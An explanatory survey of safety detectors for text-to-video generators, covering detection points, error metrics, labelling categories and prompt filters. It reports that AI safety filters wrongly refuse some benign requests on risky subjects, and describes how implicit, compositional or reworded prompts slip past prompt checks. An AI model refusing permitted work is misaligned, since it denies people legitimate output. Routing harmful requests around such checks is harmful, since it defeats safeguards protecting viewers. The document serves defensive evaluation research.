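# Detecting unsafe content in videos made by text-to-video models

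## How text-to-video models work and where a safety detector can look

A text-to-video model, or generator, turns a written request, called a prompt, into a short video. Each video, or clip, is an ordered series of still frames. Generators can produce gory, sexual or frightening clips. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the safety document for a generator released that September, lists violence, self-harm, terrorist material and sexual content among the things Sora 2 might produce without safeguards. Companies and researchers therefore build detectors, programs that score a prompt, a frame, a clip or the generator's internal numbers as safe or unsafe.

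People often confuse detecting unsafe content with detecting deepfakes. A deepfake is a fabricated video that puts a real person's face on someone else's body, and a deepfake detector tests whether footage is genuine. Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, point out that every video from a generator is fake by that test. The detector would flag a generated video of a kitten as well as one of a stabbing, so it wouldn't help someone who wants to block only the stabbing. The two tasks overlap in some cases, most obviously pornographic deepfakes of famous people.

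Telling whether a video was made by AI is a third task, which OpenAI handled separately with metadata recording a file's origin, a visible moving watermark and an internal program for recognising the company's own output. OpenAI reasoned that a content classifier cannot easily catch some deceptive videos because they depend so much on context, but that a label of origin might still help.

### From prompt to clip

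The usual generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it little by little until a video remains. Coalson, Aahad and colleagues (2026), in *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults*, describe the typical design as three parts that run one after the other:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning.
2. A large neural network removes noise over many passes, guided by those numbers. Each pass is a denoising step, and the same network runs at every step.
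3. A decoder turns the result into frames that a person can watch.

The network in the middle works on a latent, a compressed numerical form of the video, rather than on pictures. According to *RGBX-Next* (2026), recent video models typically shrink a video eightfold in height, eightfold in width and fourfold in time. *Latent Space Probing for Adult Content Detection in Video Generative Models* (Khatri and Prabhu, 2026) examines CogVideoX, an open-source generator that uses the same ratios and stores 16 numbers at each position, where a pixel has three (red, green and blue). Its latent therefore has 256 times fewer positions than the original video and 48 times fewer numbers.

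The compression reduces the computation needed to generate a video, but it makes a detector harder to build. *InGuard* (2026), which presents a detector for image generators, explains that the compressed latents differ from ordinary pictures in their number of channels, their resolution and the spread of their values, so a classifier trained on photographs needs adapting before it can process them.

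To train the network, developers take real videos, compress them and mix in noise. Pang and colleagues write the mixture as

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean latent, ε is random noise of the same size, and xₜ is the noisy latent at step t. The number ᾱₜ lies between 0 and 1 and fixes how much of the original survives. Near 1 the latent is almost clean, and near 0 it is almost pure noise. The network's task is to look at xₜ and predict the noise in it. Newer generators such as Wan 2.1 use a simpler recipe, which *VideoSketcher* (2026) sets out:

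xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

At t = 0.3, the latent is 70% video and 30% noise. Both methods take a weighted sum of a video and noise, and the difference between them hardly matters for a detector.

To make a new clip, the generator starts with noise and removes some of it at each step. Fifty steps is typical. Pang and colleagues chose 50 because earlier work had found that it gave nearly the same quality as 1,000. Some newer generators need far fewer because their developers trained them to imitate a slower model in a handful of steps. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a generator that needs four.

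A detector can get something useful out of this process before it ends. At any step the noisy latent is known, and so is the network's current guess at the noise, ε̂. Rearranging the first equation gives an estimate of the finished latent:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

This works as a preview. It is vague in the first steps and sharpens as the model removes noise, and how soon it is clear enough to use depends on the generator. Pang and colleagues tested three generators and found that MagicTime and AnimateDiff gave usable previews almost at once, while VideoCrafter's earliest previews contained no recognisable objects.

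### Four places to look

A safety detector can check the prompt before the video is generated, which takes very little time. Cao and colleagues timed several detectors on one system, and their prompt filter took 0.04 seconds per video, compared with 13.1 seconds to generate about five seconds of footage. Blocking a prompt also avoids all the computation needed to generate the video. However, the filter checks only the request, so it cannot detect harm in the video that the prompt does not state.

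**The latent during generation.** A detector here works from the video as it forms, so clever wording in the prompt matters less. It also allows the operator to stop early. Pang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation*, recorded how many seconds each of their generators took to reach a given step:

| Generator | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 50 (finished) |
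|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicTime | 5 | 8 | 17 | 34 | 85.4 |
| AnimateDiff | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 27 |
| VideoCrafter | 2 | 5 | 11 | 23 | 56.9 |

Stopping MagicTime at step 5 therefore saves about nine tenths of the generation time, but only for clips that the detector stops. The detector also has to run on all the other clips, so a service with mostly harmless requests would save little. Pang and colleagues claim the tenfold saving for the case of many unsafe prompts.

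A detector can also read the finished latent after the last denoising step, just before decoding. Khatri and Prabhu did this with small classifiers that took about 5 milliseconds per clip. They compare this with the 3 to 5 seconds reported for SafeWatch, a guard model with 8 billion parameters that reads decoded video. They acknowledge that SafeWatch covers many more kinds of harm, while their classifiers cover only adult content.

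A check at the end of denoising can save only the decoding time, and how much that matters depends on the generator. Cao and colleagues timed a four-step system that produces video in short pieces. Each piece took 996 milliseconds of denoising, 249 of updating the generator's record of earlier pieces and 629 of decoding, so decoding was a third of the total. A four-step generator has much less denoising to skip than a 50-step one, so waiting until the end to check wastes less time. Their detector reads the network's internal activity at the last step and adds 1.8 milliseconds per piece.

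Once the decoder has run, a detector can score the finished frames one at a time, using tools originally built for photographs. The video has already been generated by then, so detecting unsafe content at this stage saves no generation time. Checking also takes longer as the number of frames grows. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, the frame checker took 2.24 seconds per video when it checked two frames per second and 4.55 seconds when it checked all sixteen.

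A frame checker cannot detect what happens from one frame to the next. Cao and colleagues give the example of a person stepping over a railing, where each frame looks ordinary but the sequence shows the danger.

**The finished clip.** The remaining option is to give a detector many frames together, in order, so that it can judge events as well as appearances. The detector is often a video language model, which takes video and text as input and answers in text. In the same comparison, a video language model that read the video in seven pieces took 1.85 seconds per video, less than the frame checker took at two frames per second. One would expect the video language model to be slower, but the image models in that frame checker were slow, so the ranking could easily change with other models.

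Video services have relied on checks before and after generation. OpenAI screened Sora 2's prompts first, and then its output frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April 2026 as the end date for Sora's website and app, and 24 September for outside developers' access. For ordinary generation, Runway, another video company, scans the inputs, generates the video and then scans the result before showing it to the user (McDowell, 2026, *Moderation in Real Time*). A live stream can't be scanned in full before it is shown, because viewers watch the first frames before the last ones exist.

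*FlowGuard* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes existing detectors as working mainly before or after generation, and detection during generation as comparatively new.

### Who can use which defence

Pang and colleagues sort defences by how much access to the generator they need. A model-free defence needs no access and checks only the prompt, the output or both. This is the only kind available to an outsider, such as a video platform whose users upload clips they made elsewhere, and such a platform usually has no prompt to check. The same output checker can also work for many generators, since they all produce ordinary frames.

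A model-read defence reads the generator's internal state without changing anything. Examples include Pang and colleagues' own method, Latent Variable Defense, and the latent classifiers of Khatri and Prabhu. Only whoever runs the generator can use such a defence. It is also harder to move to a different generator, because each family of models has its own latent format. *FlowGuard* treats that transfer as a central difficulty even for still images.

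Model-write defences, such as retraining a generator until it can no longer depict nudity (concept erasure), prevent unsafe output and do not detect it.

Neither kind of detector helps if the user does not run it, and better engineering will not fix that. Some developers publish their generator's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so anyone can run a copy at home. Cao and colleagues note that prompt filters do not run in such deployments, and neither does any other detector that the user chooses to leave out.

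### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which the detector flags its input. The operator decides separately what to do after a flag. Khatri and Prabhu suggest that the operator could withhold the clip or send it to a human reviewer.

Suppose a detector scores 100 clips, of which 20 are unsafe (the numbers are invented):

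| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clips | 18 caught | 2 misses | 20 |
| Harmless clips | 4 false alarms | 76 correctly passed | 80 |

A miss, or false negative, is an unsafe clip that the detector lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless clip that it flags. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of unsafe clips that the detector catches. If it catches 18 out of 20, its recall is 90% and its miss rate is 10%. The true negative rate is the share of harmless clips that the detector does not flag. If it correctly passes 76 out of 80, its true negative rate is 95% and its false alarm rate is 5%.

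Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 94%, but it is a poor guide by itself. A program that passed every clip would catch nothing and still be 80% accurate on this set, and its accuracy would be even higher on a set with a smaller share of unsafe clips.

A service wants to stop harmful clips without blocking harmless requests, and a detector's threshold trades one goal against the other. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe clips but also flags more harmless ones. Pang and colleagues found a rather extreme case when they adapted an image-safety method called Unsafe Diffusion to check MagicTime's finished videos. Its recall was 0.98, but its true negative rate was only 0.56, meaning it flagged 44% of harmless clips.

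For this reason, OpenAI reported two figures for each category of harm in Sora 2, one for unsafe content blocked and one for harmless content allowed through. Khatri and Prabhu similarly argue that false alarms in a creative tool stop people from making legitimate work, and they would rather have humans review borderline cases than have them suppressed automatically.

All of these rates also depend on which 20 clips someone labeled unsafe beforehand. If two reasonable people would label different clips, the detector's recall can differ depending on whose labels are used.

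## Deciding what counts as unsafe and labelling examples

Whether a detector's verdict counts as correct depends on what the dataset defines as unsafe. Pang and colleagues sort unsafe videos into five categories, none of which covers drugs. If a detector labelled a clip of a man injecting heroin as safe, and the clip showed no blood or nudity, the verdict would be correct on their dataset. Other researchers do list drugs, so the same verdict would be a miss on their datasets.

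Anyone building a detector has to decide which kinds of content count as unsafe, then find example clips and label them. The detector learns from those labels, and researchers usually measure its recall against them too, so the recall figure doesn't account for unsafe content that the definitions leave out.

### How one team arrived at five categories

Pang and colleagues began with prompts that other researchers had gathered to test image generators. One collection held 500 prompts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and 404 from Lexica, a website of image prompts. Another, I2P, held 4,703 from Lexica. The team used MagicTime to generate 5,607 videos from these prompts. After removing duplicates and badly generated videos, they had 2,112.

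People had written these prompts for still pictures, so the prompts rarely describe one event leading to another. The videos seem to have the same limit. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report in *VSG-Safe* that the clips average only 16 frames, that a single frame is enough to show whatever is wrong with a clip, and that many of the people and objects are blurry or distorted. They were presenting a rival dataset, so they had a reason to be critical, but the frame count is easy to check.

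Pang and colleagues didn't want to borrow a list of categories made for images, so they looked for categories in the videos themselves:

1. They ran every frame through CLIP, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. They then averaged the lists, which left one list per video.
2. They used k-means, an algorithm that groups similar items, and tried different numbers of groups from 2 to 30. The videos fell most naturally into 23 clusters.
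3. Three of the authors looked at the ten videos nearest the centre of each cluster and wrote descriptions of what they saw.
4. They compared descriptions, discussed the differences and revised them. Finally they dropped the harmless clusters and merged the others into themes.

Averaging across frames in step 1 discarded their order. The clustering was therefore very unlikely to produce a category such as "harmless objects that turn into a threat", even if the videos had contained examples.

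To check whether the three authors agreed, the team calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between the coders and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if they had assigned codes at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The first round scored 0.39, which is poor, and the second scored 0.83, just above the 0.8 that researchers often ask for. A similar measure, Fleiss' kappa, rose from 0.56 to 0.94. The same three people produced the second score after discussing their differences, so it shows that they had settled on a shared vocabulary, but not that other people would use the words in the same way.

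The result was five categories: distorted or weird, terrifying, pornographic, violent or bloody, and political. Fifteen of the 23 clusters fit at least one category, and some fit several. For example, the authors labelled a cluster of broken faces with blood on them as distorted, terrifying and violent. Other choices are debatable, such as labelling a cluster described as a naked man sleeping as pornographic and one described as a disheartened woman as distorted.

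### What 403 viewers made of the clips

The team wanted labels that didn't depend on their own opinions, so they recruited 600 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded the 197 who failed an attention check, leaving 403. Each participant watched 30 videos, said whether each one was unsafe and, if so, chose from the five categories or "Other". This produced about 12,000 judgements, an average of between five and six per video, though some videos had as few as two.

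Participants consistently judged 937 of the 2,112 videos (44%) unsafe. Every video was generated from a prompt in an unsafe collection, so the rest either failed to show what the prompt asked for or didn't bother viewers enough to be consistently judged unsafe.

A video kept a category label only if more than half of the people who had called it unsafe also chose that category. People who thought the video was fine had no say in this. Videos could belong to several categories, so the columns below add up to more than their totals:

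| Category | What it covers | MagicTime | VideoCrafter | AnimateDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted/Weird | Twisted faces and figures, bizarre objects | 590 | 571 | 586 |
| Terrifying | Monsters, frightening objects and expressions | 579 | 564 | 577 |
| Pornographic | Exposed bodies, sexual activity | 445 | 353 | 391 |
| Violent/Bloody | Fights, weapons, wounds, blood | 204 | 197 | 204 |
| Political | Politically related content, such as Trump or Biden | 39 | 79 | 75 |
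| All unsafe videos | | 937 | 931 | 945 |

Only the labels in the MagicTime column come from the participants. The authors labelled the videos from the other two generators themselves, after reviewing the participants' responses. They therefore supplied about two thirds of the unsafe labels across the three generators, although the project had set out to avoid relying on the authors' own judgements.

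The participants weren't a neutral sample either. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the survey to the United States may bias the labels, and that the prompts may leave out content that people of some countries or religions would consider unsafe. There is probably another bias, which they don't discuss. They rightly warned people about the content before the survey and let anyone leave, but people who are easily frightened presumably stayed away, and their opinions matter most for the terrifying category.

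High agreement is much easier to reach when the labellers helped write the categories. *VSG-Safe* reports that five of its authors labelled the dataset, and that all five agreed on 94.63% of the videos.

The most obvious weakness of a detector trained on Pang and colleagues' labels is its small number of political examples. The team generally trained on 80% of the videos and tested on the rest, which for MagicTime would leave about 31 political clips for training and 8 for testing. Missing one more of those 8 clips would lower recall by 12.5 percentage points. Pang and colleagues attribute their detector's lower accuracy on political clips early in generation to the small sample, because a detector trained on so few examples tends to memorise them instead of learning what they have in common.

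The political category came from just two clusters, one of Trump talking and one of people and objects resembling Hitler and other political material. A detector could do well on these clips by recognising two faces, yet miss a fabricated scene of officials burning ballots. Adding more political clips of the same kind wouldn't help much.

The twisted faces in the largest category often result from a weak generator, so a detector trained on these clips may learn to treat bad rendering as a sign of unsafe content. Violent clips from newer generators, which draw faces properly, would lack that clue.

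### How other lists compare

Other researchers started from written rules instead of clusters. *SAFESORA* (Dai, Chen and colleagues) adapted film ratings and an advertising industry framework into 12 harm tags. *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues) based its 14 categories on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and a survey of dozens of AI safety practitioners. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) used government regulations, laws and social media policies from different regions to choose six broad categories, which contain more than two dozen narrower ones.

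Zhang and colleagues took seven categories from earlier technical papers. They decline to define "unsafe" because they say no definition is generally accepted, and they present their list only as the scope of a classification task. New lists keep appearing, including one in *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) with ten categories for videos made from a starting picture and a text prompt.

The table shows where gore, sex, fear and politics belong in five of these lists:

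| List | Gore | Sex | Fear | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues: 5 categories | Violent/Bloody | Pornographic | Terrifying; partly Distorted/Weird | Political |
| Dai and colleagues: 12 tags | Violence, Injury, Gory Content | Adult, Explicit Sexual Content | No tag of its own | Debated Sensitive Social Issue is the nearest |
| Miao and colleagues: 14 categories | Gore, separate from Violence | Pornography; Borderline Pornography | Disturbing Content | Public Figures; Political Sensitivity; Misinformation and Falsehoods |
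| Zhang and colleagues: 7 categories | Disturbing attributes; physical violence | Sexually explicit | Partly disturbing attributes | None |
| Chen and colleagues: 6 categories | "Extremely disturbing content", filed under hate and extremism | Sexual Content | Partly "extremely disturbing content" | None by name; misinformation and extremism overlap with it |

Every list of unsafe content covers sex and gore in some form, but only some include fear or politics. Two lists may also put the same content under different headings. Chen and colleagues' benchmark puts gore and self-harm under "extremism", so a detector's extremism score depends partly on how it handles them. Comparing two detectors category by category therefore requires checking what each category includes.

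Three of Miao and colleagues' categories describe how the harm appears and could apply to almost any subject. They cover actions that are unsafe only as a sequence, objects that change into something unsafe, and elements that become unsafe when the viewer connects them. In one example, a billboard shows half of an obscenity and then the other half. Neither half is unsafe by itself, so a labeller who saw only single frames would mark them all as safe.

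Unlike the others, Dai and colleagues had workers judge the prompt and the video together, because a video can look harmless until one reads the prompt. These labels suit a company that runs a generator, but a detector given only the video could not reproduce all of them.

Dai and colleagues' dataset is much larger than Pang and colleagues', with 57,333 videos from 14,711 prompts. About 49% of the prompts could have led to something harmful, but only 24% of the prompt-video pairs received a harm tag. Dai and colleagues attribute part of the difference to generators that didn't follow instructions well. The labels may also be incomplete, since the team suspects that some workers stopped after finding the most fitting tag.

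Of the pairs with a harm tag, 56% were tagged for sexual content, 17% for violence, and only about 5% for debated social issues.

Dai and colleagues let workers use their own sense of harm when labelling, and acknowledge that the labels are subjective and vary with culture and education. A professional team checked the labels and the researchers spot-checked a fifth of each batch, which would catch careless work but not make the labels less subjective. A video language model trained on the labels agreed with human judgements on 83% of the test set. Some of the remaining 17% must be cases where another person would also have disagreed, though there is no way to tell how many.

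### Fear and politics

Whether a video is frightening depends on the viewer. Pang and colleagues' terrifying category includes a cluster of part-monster, part-human creatures that they compare to Shrek, the hero of a children's film. Many adults would find these creatures funny, but a three-year-old might be frightened. Miao and colleagues define disturbing content as offensive, shocking or unsettling, including horror elements "far removed from reality". By that definition, a detector would be right to flag every horror film trailer, but a studio using a video generator to plan such a film would consider the same flags false alarms.

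A "terrifying" label therefore needs a specified audience. None of the five lists grades clips by viewer age, although Dai and colleagues drew on film ratings, which do.

"Political" is harder still, because people use the word for several different objections. They may object that a clip uses a real politician's face, spreads a lie, promotes a hateful movement or will merely start an argument. Pang and colleagues' description of the category covers both a fake clip of Trump declaring war and a dull clip of him reading a speech.

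Miao and colleagues put some of these objections into separate categories. Their example prompts include Barack Obama jumping into a pool with a girl (public figures), Ku Klux Klan members filling a street (political sensitivity) and a second fire at Notre-Dame cathedral (misinformation). The separation helps, but the same frames of a Klan march could be propaganda or a scene from a film about the civil rights movement. Political sensitivity also includes "derogatory depictions of political figures", which covers most political cartoons, and the list has no exception for satire. Miao and colleagues warn that their prompts might lead to overcorrection and censorship.

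Some of these categories also depend on facts that aren't in the clip. The public figures category covers the use of someone's likeness without permission, but a clip doesn't show whether the person gave permission. Whether a clip is misinformation depends on what really happened. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models like theirs cannot check facts directly and have to rely on contextual cues and signs of fakery, which don't distinguish a video generated as a joke from one generated to deceive.

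Suppose five of the 76 harmless clips passed by the hypothetical detector in the previous section were satires of politicians. A service that bans politicians' likenesses would count those five as misses. The detector would then have caught 18 of 25 unsafe clips instead of 18 of 20, and its recall would fall from 90% to 72%, even though its output had not changed.

### Fixed categories or a written policy

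One way to build a detector is to fix the categories in advance and train on examples of each. Researchers can then collect clips for every category and report recall for each one. The classifier can be small and fast, and it gives consistent answers over time, but changing the categories requires new examples and more training. Pang and colleagues trained separate models for each of their five categories, so adding drugs would mean collecting and labelling drug clips and training another set of models.

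The alternative is a detector that takes the rules as input along with the video. SafeWatch, by Chen and colleagues, checks the video against a set of written policies and gives a yes or no for each, with an explanation. An operator who decides to allow satire can rewrite a paragraph of the policy. Short rules can also settle cases that a category name leaves open. In one set of instructions for a language model, Zhang and colleagues count smoking as unsafe but a controlled handover of a weapon as safe. Many people would disagree with both decisions, but written rules let them see what was decided.

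Chen and colleagues tested whether their detector could apply policies that were not in its training data. Its accuracy was 81.8% on child safety, 87.8% on firearms and 78.5% on road accidents, compared with 77.0%, 85.6% and 67.3% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. This is good evidence that a written policy can replace new training for fairly concrete subjects. However, guns are easy to recognise, and none of the three policies required the detector to tell satire from propaganda.

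In a test closer to what an operator would want, Chen and colleagues picked one of the narrower categories at random, declared it safe and checked whether the detector adapted. Average accuracy was 64.5%, compared with about 72% under the standard policies. Accuracy was almost the same, 64.7%, when they only shuffled and reworded the policies, so the wording alone may account for most of the loss. That is worrying for anyone who plans to edit a policy often. The test is also a poor measure of whether the detector applied the exception, because allowing one of more than two dozen narrower categories changes the right answer for only a small share of clips. A detector that ignored the change would still score nearly as well.

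On this evidence, fixed categories suit pornography and gore, where examples are plentiful and most services want similar rules. Written policies make more sense for fear and politics, because a children's app and a horror studio need opposite rules. But to measure how often a detector using a written policy misses unsafe clips, an operator still needs clips that people have labelled under that policy, and each time the policy is rewritten, some of those labels go out of date.

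### Where the law draws the line

A company can choose how much horror to allow, but it has much less choice about some sexual content. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned "nudification" apps, which turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

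None of the five lists has a category for fake nudes of real people. A pornography detector would catch many of them, because it detects nudity regardless of who is shown. That is enough for a service that bans all nudity, but one that permits adult content has to know whether the person is real and has consented. For that it would need information from outside the clip, such as whether the user uploaded someone's photograph.

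Developers can't test detectors for child sexual abuse material in the ordinary way. To estimate recall for gore, a developer can generate gory clips and count how many the detector catches. Generating child sexual abuse material is a crime in many countries, even if no real child appears in it, and testing a filter is generally no defence. Researchers also couldn't recruit several hundred strangers to label it. Chen and colleagues' benchmark includes 500 videos labelled "child abuse", but they belong to the harassment and bullying category, so they don't provide test examples of sexual abuse material.

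Developers can separately test whether one classifier recognises nudity in clips of adults and whether another recognises children in ordinary footage. Even if both do well, they may still fail when used together, and these tests would not reveal it. Companies can also compare files with databases of known illegal material, which detects old files that are uploaded again but misses newly generated clips because they aren't in any database.

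## Checking the prompt before generation

OpenAI, Runway and the chipmaker NVIDIA all check a prompt before generating a video from it. The check is quick, and refusing a prompt saves the computing needed to make the video. OpenAI also blocks inputs first for safety, because the disallowed video is then never made.

McDowell writes that Runway needs a much faster input check when it streams a video during generation, because users expect the stream to start almost at once.

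### Three kinds of prompt check

The simplest check is a word list. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes the one NVIDIA uses in Cosmos, a family of generators that produce training footage for robots and self-driving cars. A program reduces each word of the prompt to its root form, so that a plural matches a singular, and rejects the whole prompt if any word is on a fixed list of objectionable words. It's easy to see why a word list blocked a prompt, but this kind of check ignores context. If the list contained "shoot", the program would reject a prompt about a wedding photographer shooting a ceremony. It would also accept a prompt that described a murder without using any listed word.

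The next kind is a text classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. NVIDIA's classifier, Aegis, is a version of Llama Guard, a language model built for this kind of classification, that NVIDIA trained further on its own data. Cosmos uses the stricter of Aegis's two versions. Its categories include violence, sexual content, weapons, drugs, suicide and harassment, and Cosmos treats any prompt outside them as safe. There is no category for politics or for merely frightening scenes, so a request for fake election footage would pass unless it also contained, say, a threat.

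The third option is to ask a general-purpose language model whether a service should refuse the prompt. Cao and colleagues' filter works this way, using a video language model that reads only the text prompt. The approach requires no labelled prompts, and an operator can change the rules by changing the question.

Some services also have a language model expand short prompts, since generators work better with more detail. The expansion can introduce unsafe content that the user never mentioned. NVIDIA's testers look specifically for this problem, according to *cosmos-transfer2.5-2b*, the company's page describing one of its Cosmos models. Cosmos therefore runs its word list and classifier on both the original and expanded prompts.

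NVIDIA's *Cosmos Guardrail* describes these checks as impossible to disable. But the licence ends the rights of anyone who bypasses them, which suggests that NVIDIA expects some users to do so. Cao and colleagues tested another developer's generator and found no mention of a safety check, a content filter or a refusal in the 71 files released with it.

### Requests that name the harm

Cao and colleagues tested their filter on 374 unsafe prompts and 225 harmless ones. Each unsafe prompt combined a subject, a harmful action, a setting and a camera movement. The actions covered pornography, violence, disturbing imagery and events that are harmful only as a sequence. The harmless prompts described everyday scenes, and some came from real users of video generators.

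The filter blocked 366 of the 374 unsafe prompts, a recall of 97.9%, and none of the harmless ones. An automatic labeller found nothing harmful in the videos generated from the eight unsafe prompts it missed. None of the detectors that examined the video itself did as well in the same comparison. In 188 of the unsafe prompts, the scene starts out ordinary and turns harmful later. The filter blocked at least 180 of these, since it missed only eight unsafe prompts in total.

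Cao and colleagues acknowledge that these were easy cases, because every unsafe prompt explicitly named the harmful content. The perfect score on the 225 harmless prompts also doesn't show that the filter never blocks such prompts. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless prompts would still have about a one in ten chance of making no mistakes on a sample of that size. On a service with a million requests a day, that error rate would mean thousands of wrongful refusals.

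Rewording can also carry a blocked request past a prompt check.

### Requests that leave the harm out

For a harder test, Cao and colleagues wrote 509 requests that never name any harm, and generated one video from each. They wrote the requests in advance and didn't drop or edit any of them after seeing the results. The last row of the table repeats the 225 harmless prompts for comparison:

| Kind of request | Requests | Filter blocked | Harmful video |
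|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit: the situation is unsafe to show, but the text leaves the unsafe part out | 150 | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Compositional: harmless details that are unsafe together, such as a butcher's shop in summer after three days without power | 132 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Drifting: an ordinary scene that starts to change, such as a hospital corridor where the lights go out one by one | 97 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
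| Benign requests in risky domains: amateur boxing, a slaughterhouse, a life drawing class | 130 | 20.8% | 23.8% |
| Everyday scenes (control) | 225 | 0.0% | 2.7% |

The filter blocked 21.8% of the 509 requests, compared with 97.9% of the prompts that named the harm. Cao and colleagues describe all 509 as written with an unsafe intention, but they also call the 130 requests about boxing, slaughterhouses and drawing classes plainly benign. Excluding those hardly changes the result, since the filter blocked about 84 of the other 379 requests, or 22.2%.

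The 21.8% figure is not the filter's recall, because most of these requests produced harmless videos and passing many of them was correct. The table's percentages correspond to about 111 blocked requests and 108 harmful videos, but they don't show how much the two groups overlap. If blocking was unrelated to the outcome within each row, the filter would have stopped about 27 of the harmful videos. It could have stopped at most 93, and the true number could also be below 27. In the compositional row, it could have stopped at most half of the 22 harmful videos, because it blocked only 11 requests.

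The filter's decisions also depended on how a request was phrased. It blocked 64% of the implicit requests that opened on an ordinary scene, but only 24% of the same requests without that opening. The opening contained nothing harmful, so the announcement that something was about to change may have triggered the filter.

### Harm that nobody asked for

Benign requests are the most difficult case for prompt checks. An amateur boxing match in a small gym and a slaughterhouse line for a report on the food industry are both reasonable things to ask for, yet 23.8% of these requests led to a video that the labeller judged harmful (95% confidence interval 17.3% to 31.9%). The rate for everyday scenes was 2.7% (1.2% to 5.7%). Cao and colleagues treat this lower rate as the labeller's error rate on ordinary footage, and it is far too low to explain the difference.

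No prompt check can solve this, because the text doesn't show which videos will turn out to be harmful. About 31 of the 130 were. To be sure of preventing them, a service would have to refuse all 130 requests, including the 99 that led to acceptable videos. The filter refused 27 of the 130. Measured by what the user asked for, its false alarm rate was zero on everyday scenes but about one in five on subjects that involve blood or bare skin. The first test therefore understates how often the filter would wrongly refuse people who work with such subjects, such as art teachers.

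The 130 requests are variations on just three scenes, with different settings and camera directions, so 23.8% shouldn't be taken as a general rate for risky subjects. The interval treats these related requests as 130 independent cases. Other subjects, such as surgery or war reporting, or another generator could give quite different results.

The labeller may also make more mistakes on these scenes than on everyday ones, because one of its components is a nudity detector and life drawing classes often have a nude model. Some of the 31 videos probably showed what the user had in mind, and whether they count as harmful depends on the service's policy. When 50 people reviewed a sample of the labeller's decisions from the main test, they upheld 96.1% of its flags if arguable cases counted as harmful, but 81.4% if those cases counted as safe. Even so, borderline nudity and blood probably don't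 explain the whole gap between 2.7% and 23.8%.

NVIDIA tests for the same problem with what it calls "accidental mishap testing", in which a tester enters a harmless prompt and looks for unsafe output. It calls this the hardest category to test because no fixed method exists for producing such accidents.

### Requests that include a picture

Many generators accept a picture along with the text and use it as the opening frame, so the text is only part of the request. *SafeGen-Bench* tests this case with 392 pairs of pictures and texts. The researchers chose opening pictures that were acceptable by themselves, had GPT-4 write a text for each that would lead to a harmful video, and reviewed the pairs by hand.

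In one example, the picture shows a pair of hands next to a knife. One text prompt makes the hands pick up the knife and chop vegetables, while another produces a video of self-harm. A detector that checks only the picture would have to classify both requests the same way, but a text check has a good chance of telling them apart because the second prompt describes the injury.

In another example, a user submits a picture of two presidential candidates and a text prompt asking for these two people to hug. Neither input looks harmful, but together they produce a convincing video of something that never happened. A text check can't detect that the request involves politicians.

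*SafeGen-Bench* compared Llama Guard, which checked the texts, with LLaVA-Guard, which checked the pictures. The text check did better on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the harmful instruction is often in the text. However, it caught only 35% of the self-harm requests and none of the misinformation requests. Across seven of the ten categories, checks that used only the text or only the picture failed 80% of the time. Each category has only about 40 text-picture pairs, and all are meant to be unsafe, so the test cannot measure false alarms.

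An obvious remedy is to check the picture and text together. Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptGuard*, built a detector that does so in three steps:

1. CLIP turns the picture and the text into separate lists of 768 numbers.
2. A small network adjusts each list in light of the other, decides how much weight each should get, and merges them.
3. The detector measures how closely the merged list matches each of 200 unsafe concepts, such as shooting or self-harm. It flags the request if the closest match scores above a threshold.

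The team then tested the detector on 2,085 new picture-and-text requests adapted from Miao and colleagues' prompts. The table gives the accuracy of several checks, depending on which input was unsafe:

| Check | Both unsafe | Only the text unsafe | Only the picture unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text only | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.500 |
| CLIP, picture only | 0.796 | 0.500 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general-purpose model that reads both | 0.948 | 0.937 | 0.759 |
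| ConceptGuard | 0.974 | 0.958 | 0.949 |

A text-only check does no better than chance when the harm is in the picture, and a better language model wouldn't help because the text is harmless. ConceptGuard's overall accuracy was 0.960 on this test and 0.976 on test examples from the team's own dataset. Most of its advantage over Qwen comes from requests that pair an unsafe picture with safe text.

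However, every unsafe request that Ma and colleagues tested had at least one input that was unsafe by itself. They didn't test requests like the hugging candidates, where both inputs are harmless and only the combination is harmful. ConceptGuard's 200 concepts come from four categories (sex, violence, hate and illegal activity), so it might well miss a hug between politicians even if it combined the inputs correctly.

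### What a prompt check adds to an output check

A service that already checks its output might wonder whether it needs a prompt check at all. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) has unusually direct evidence, though for still pictures. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden images, had an automatic grader pick out the images that broke its rules, and counted how many of those each check would have caught. It did this for the standard mode and for a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request before making the picture:

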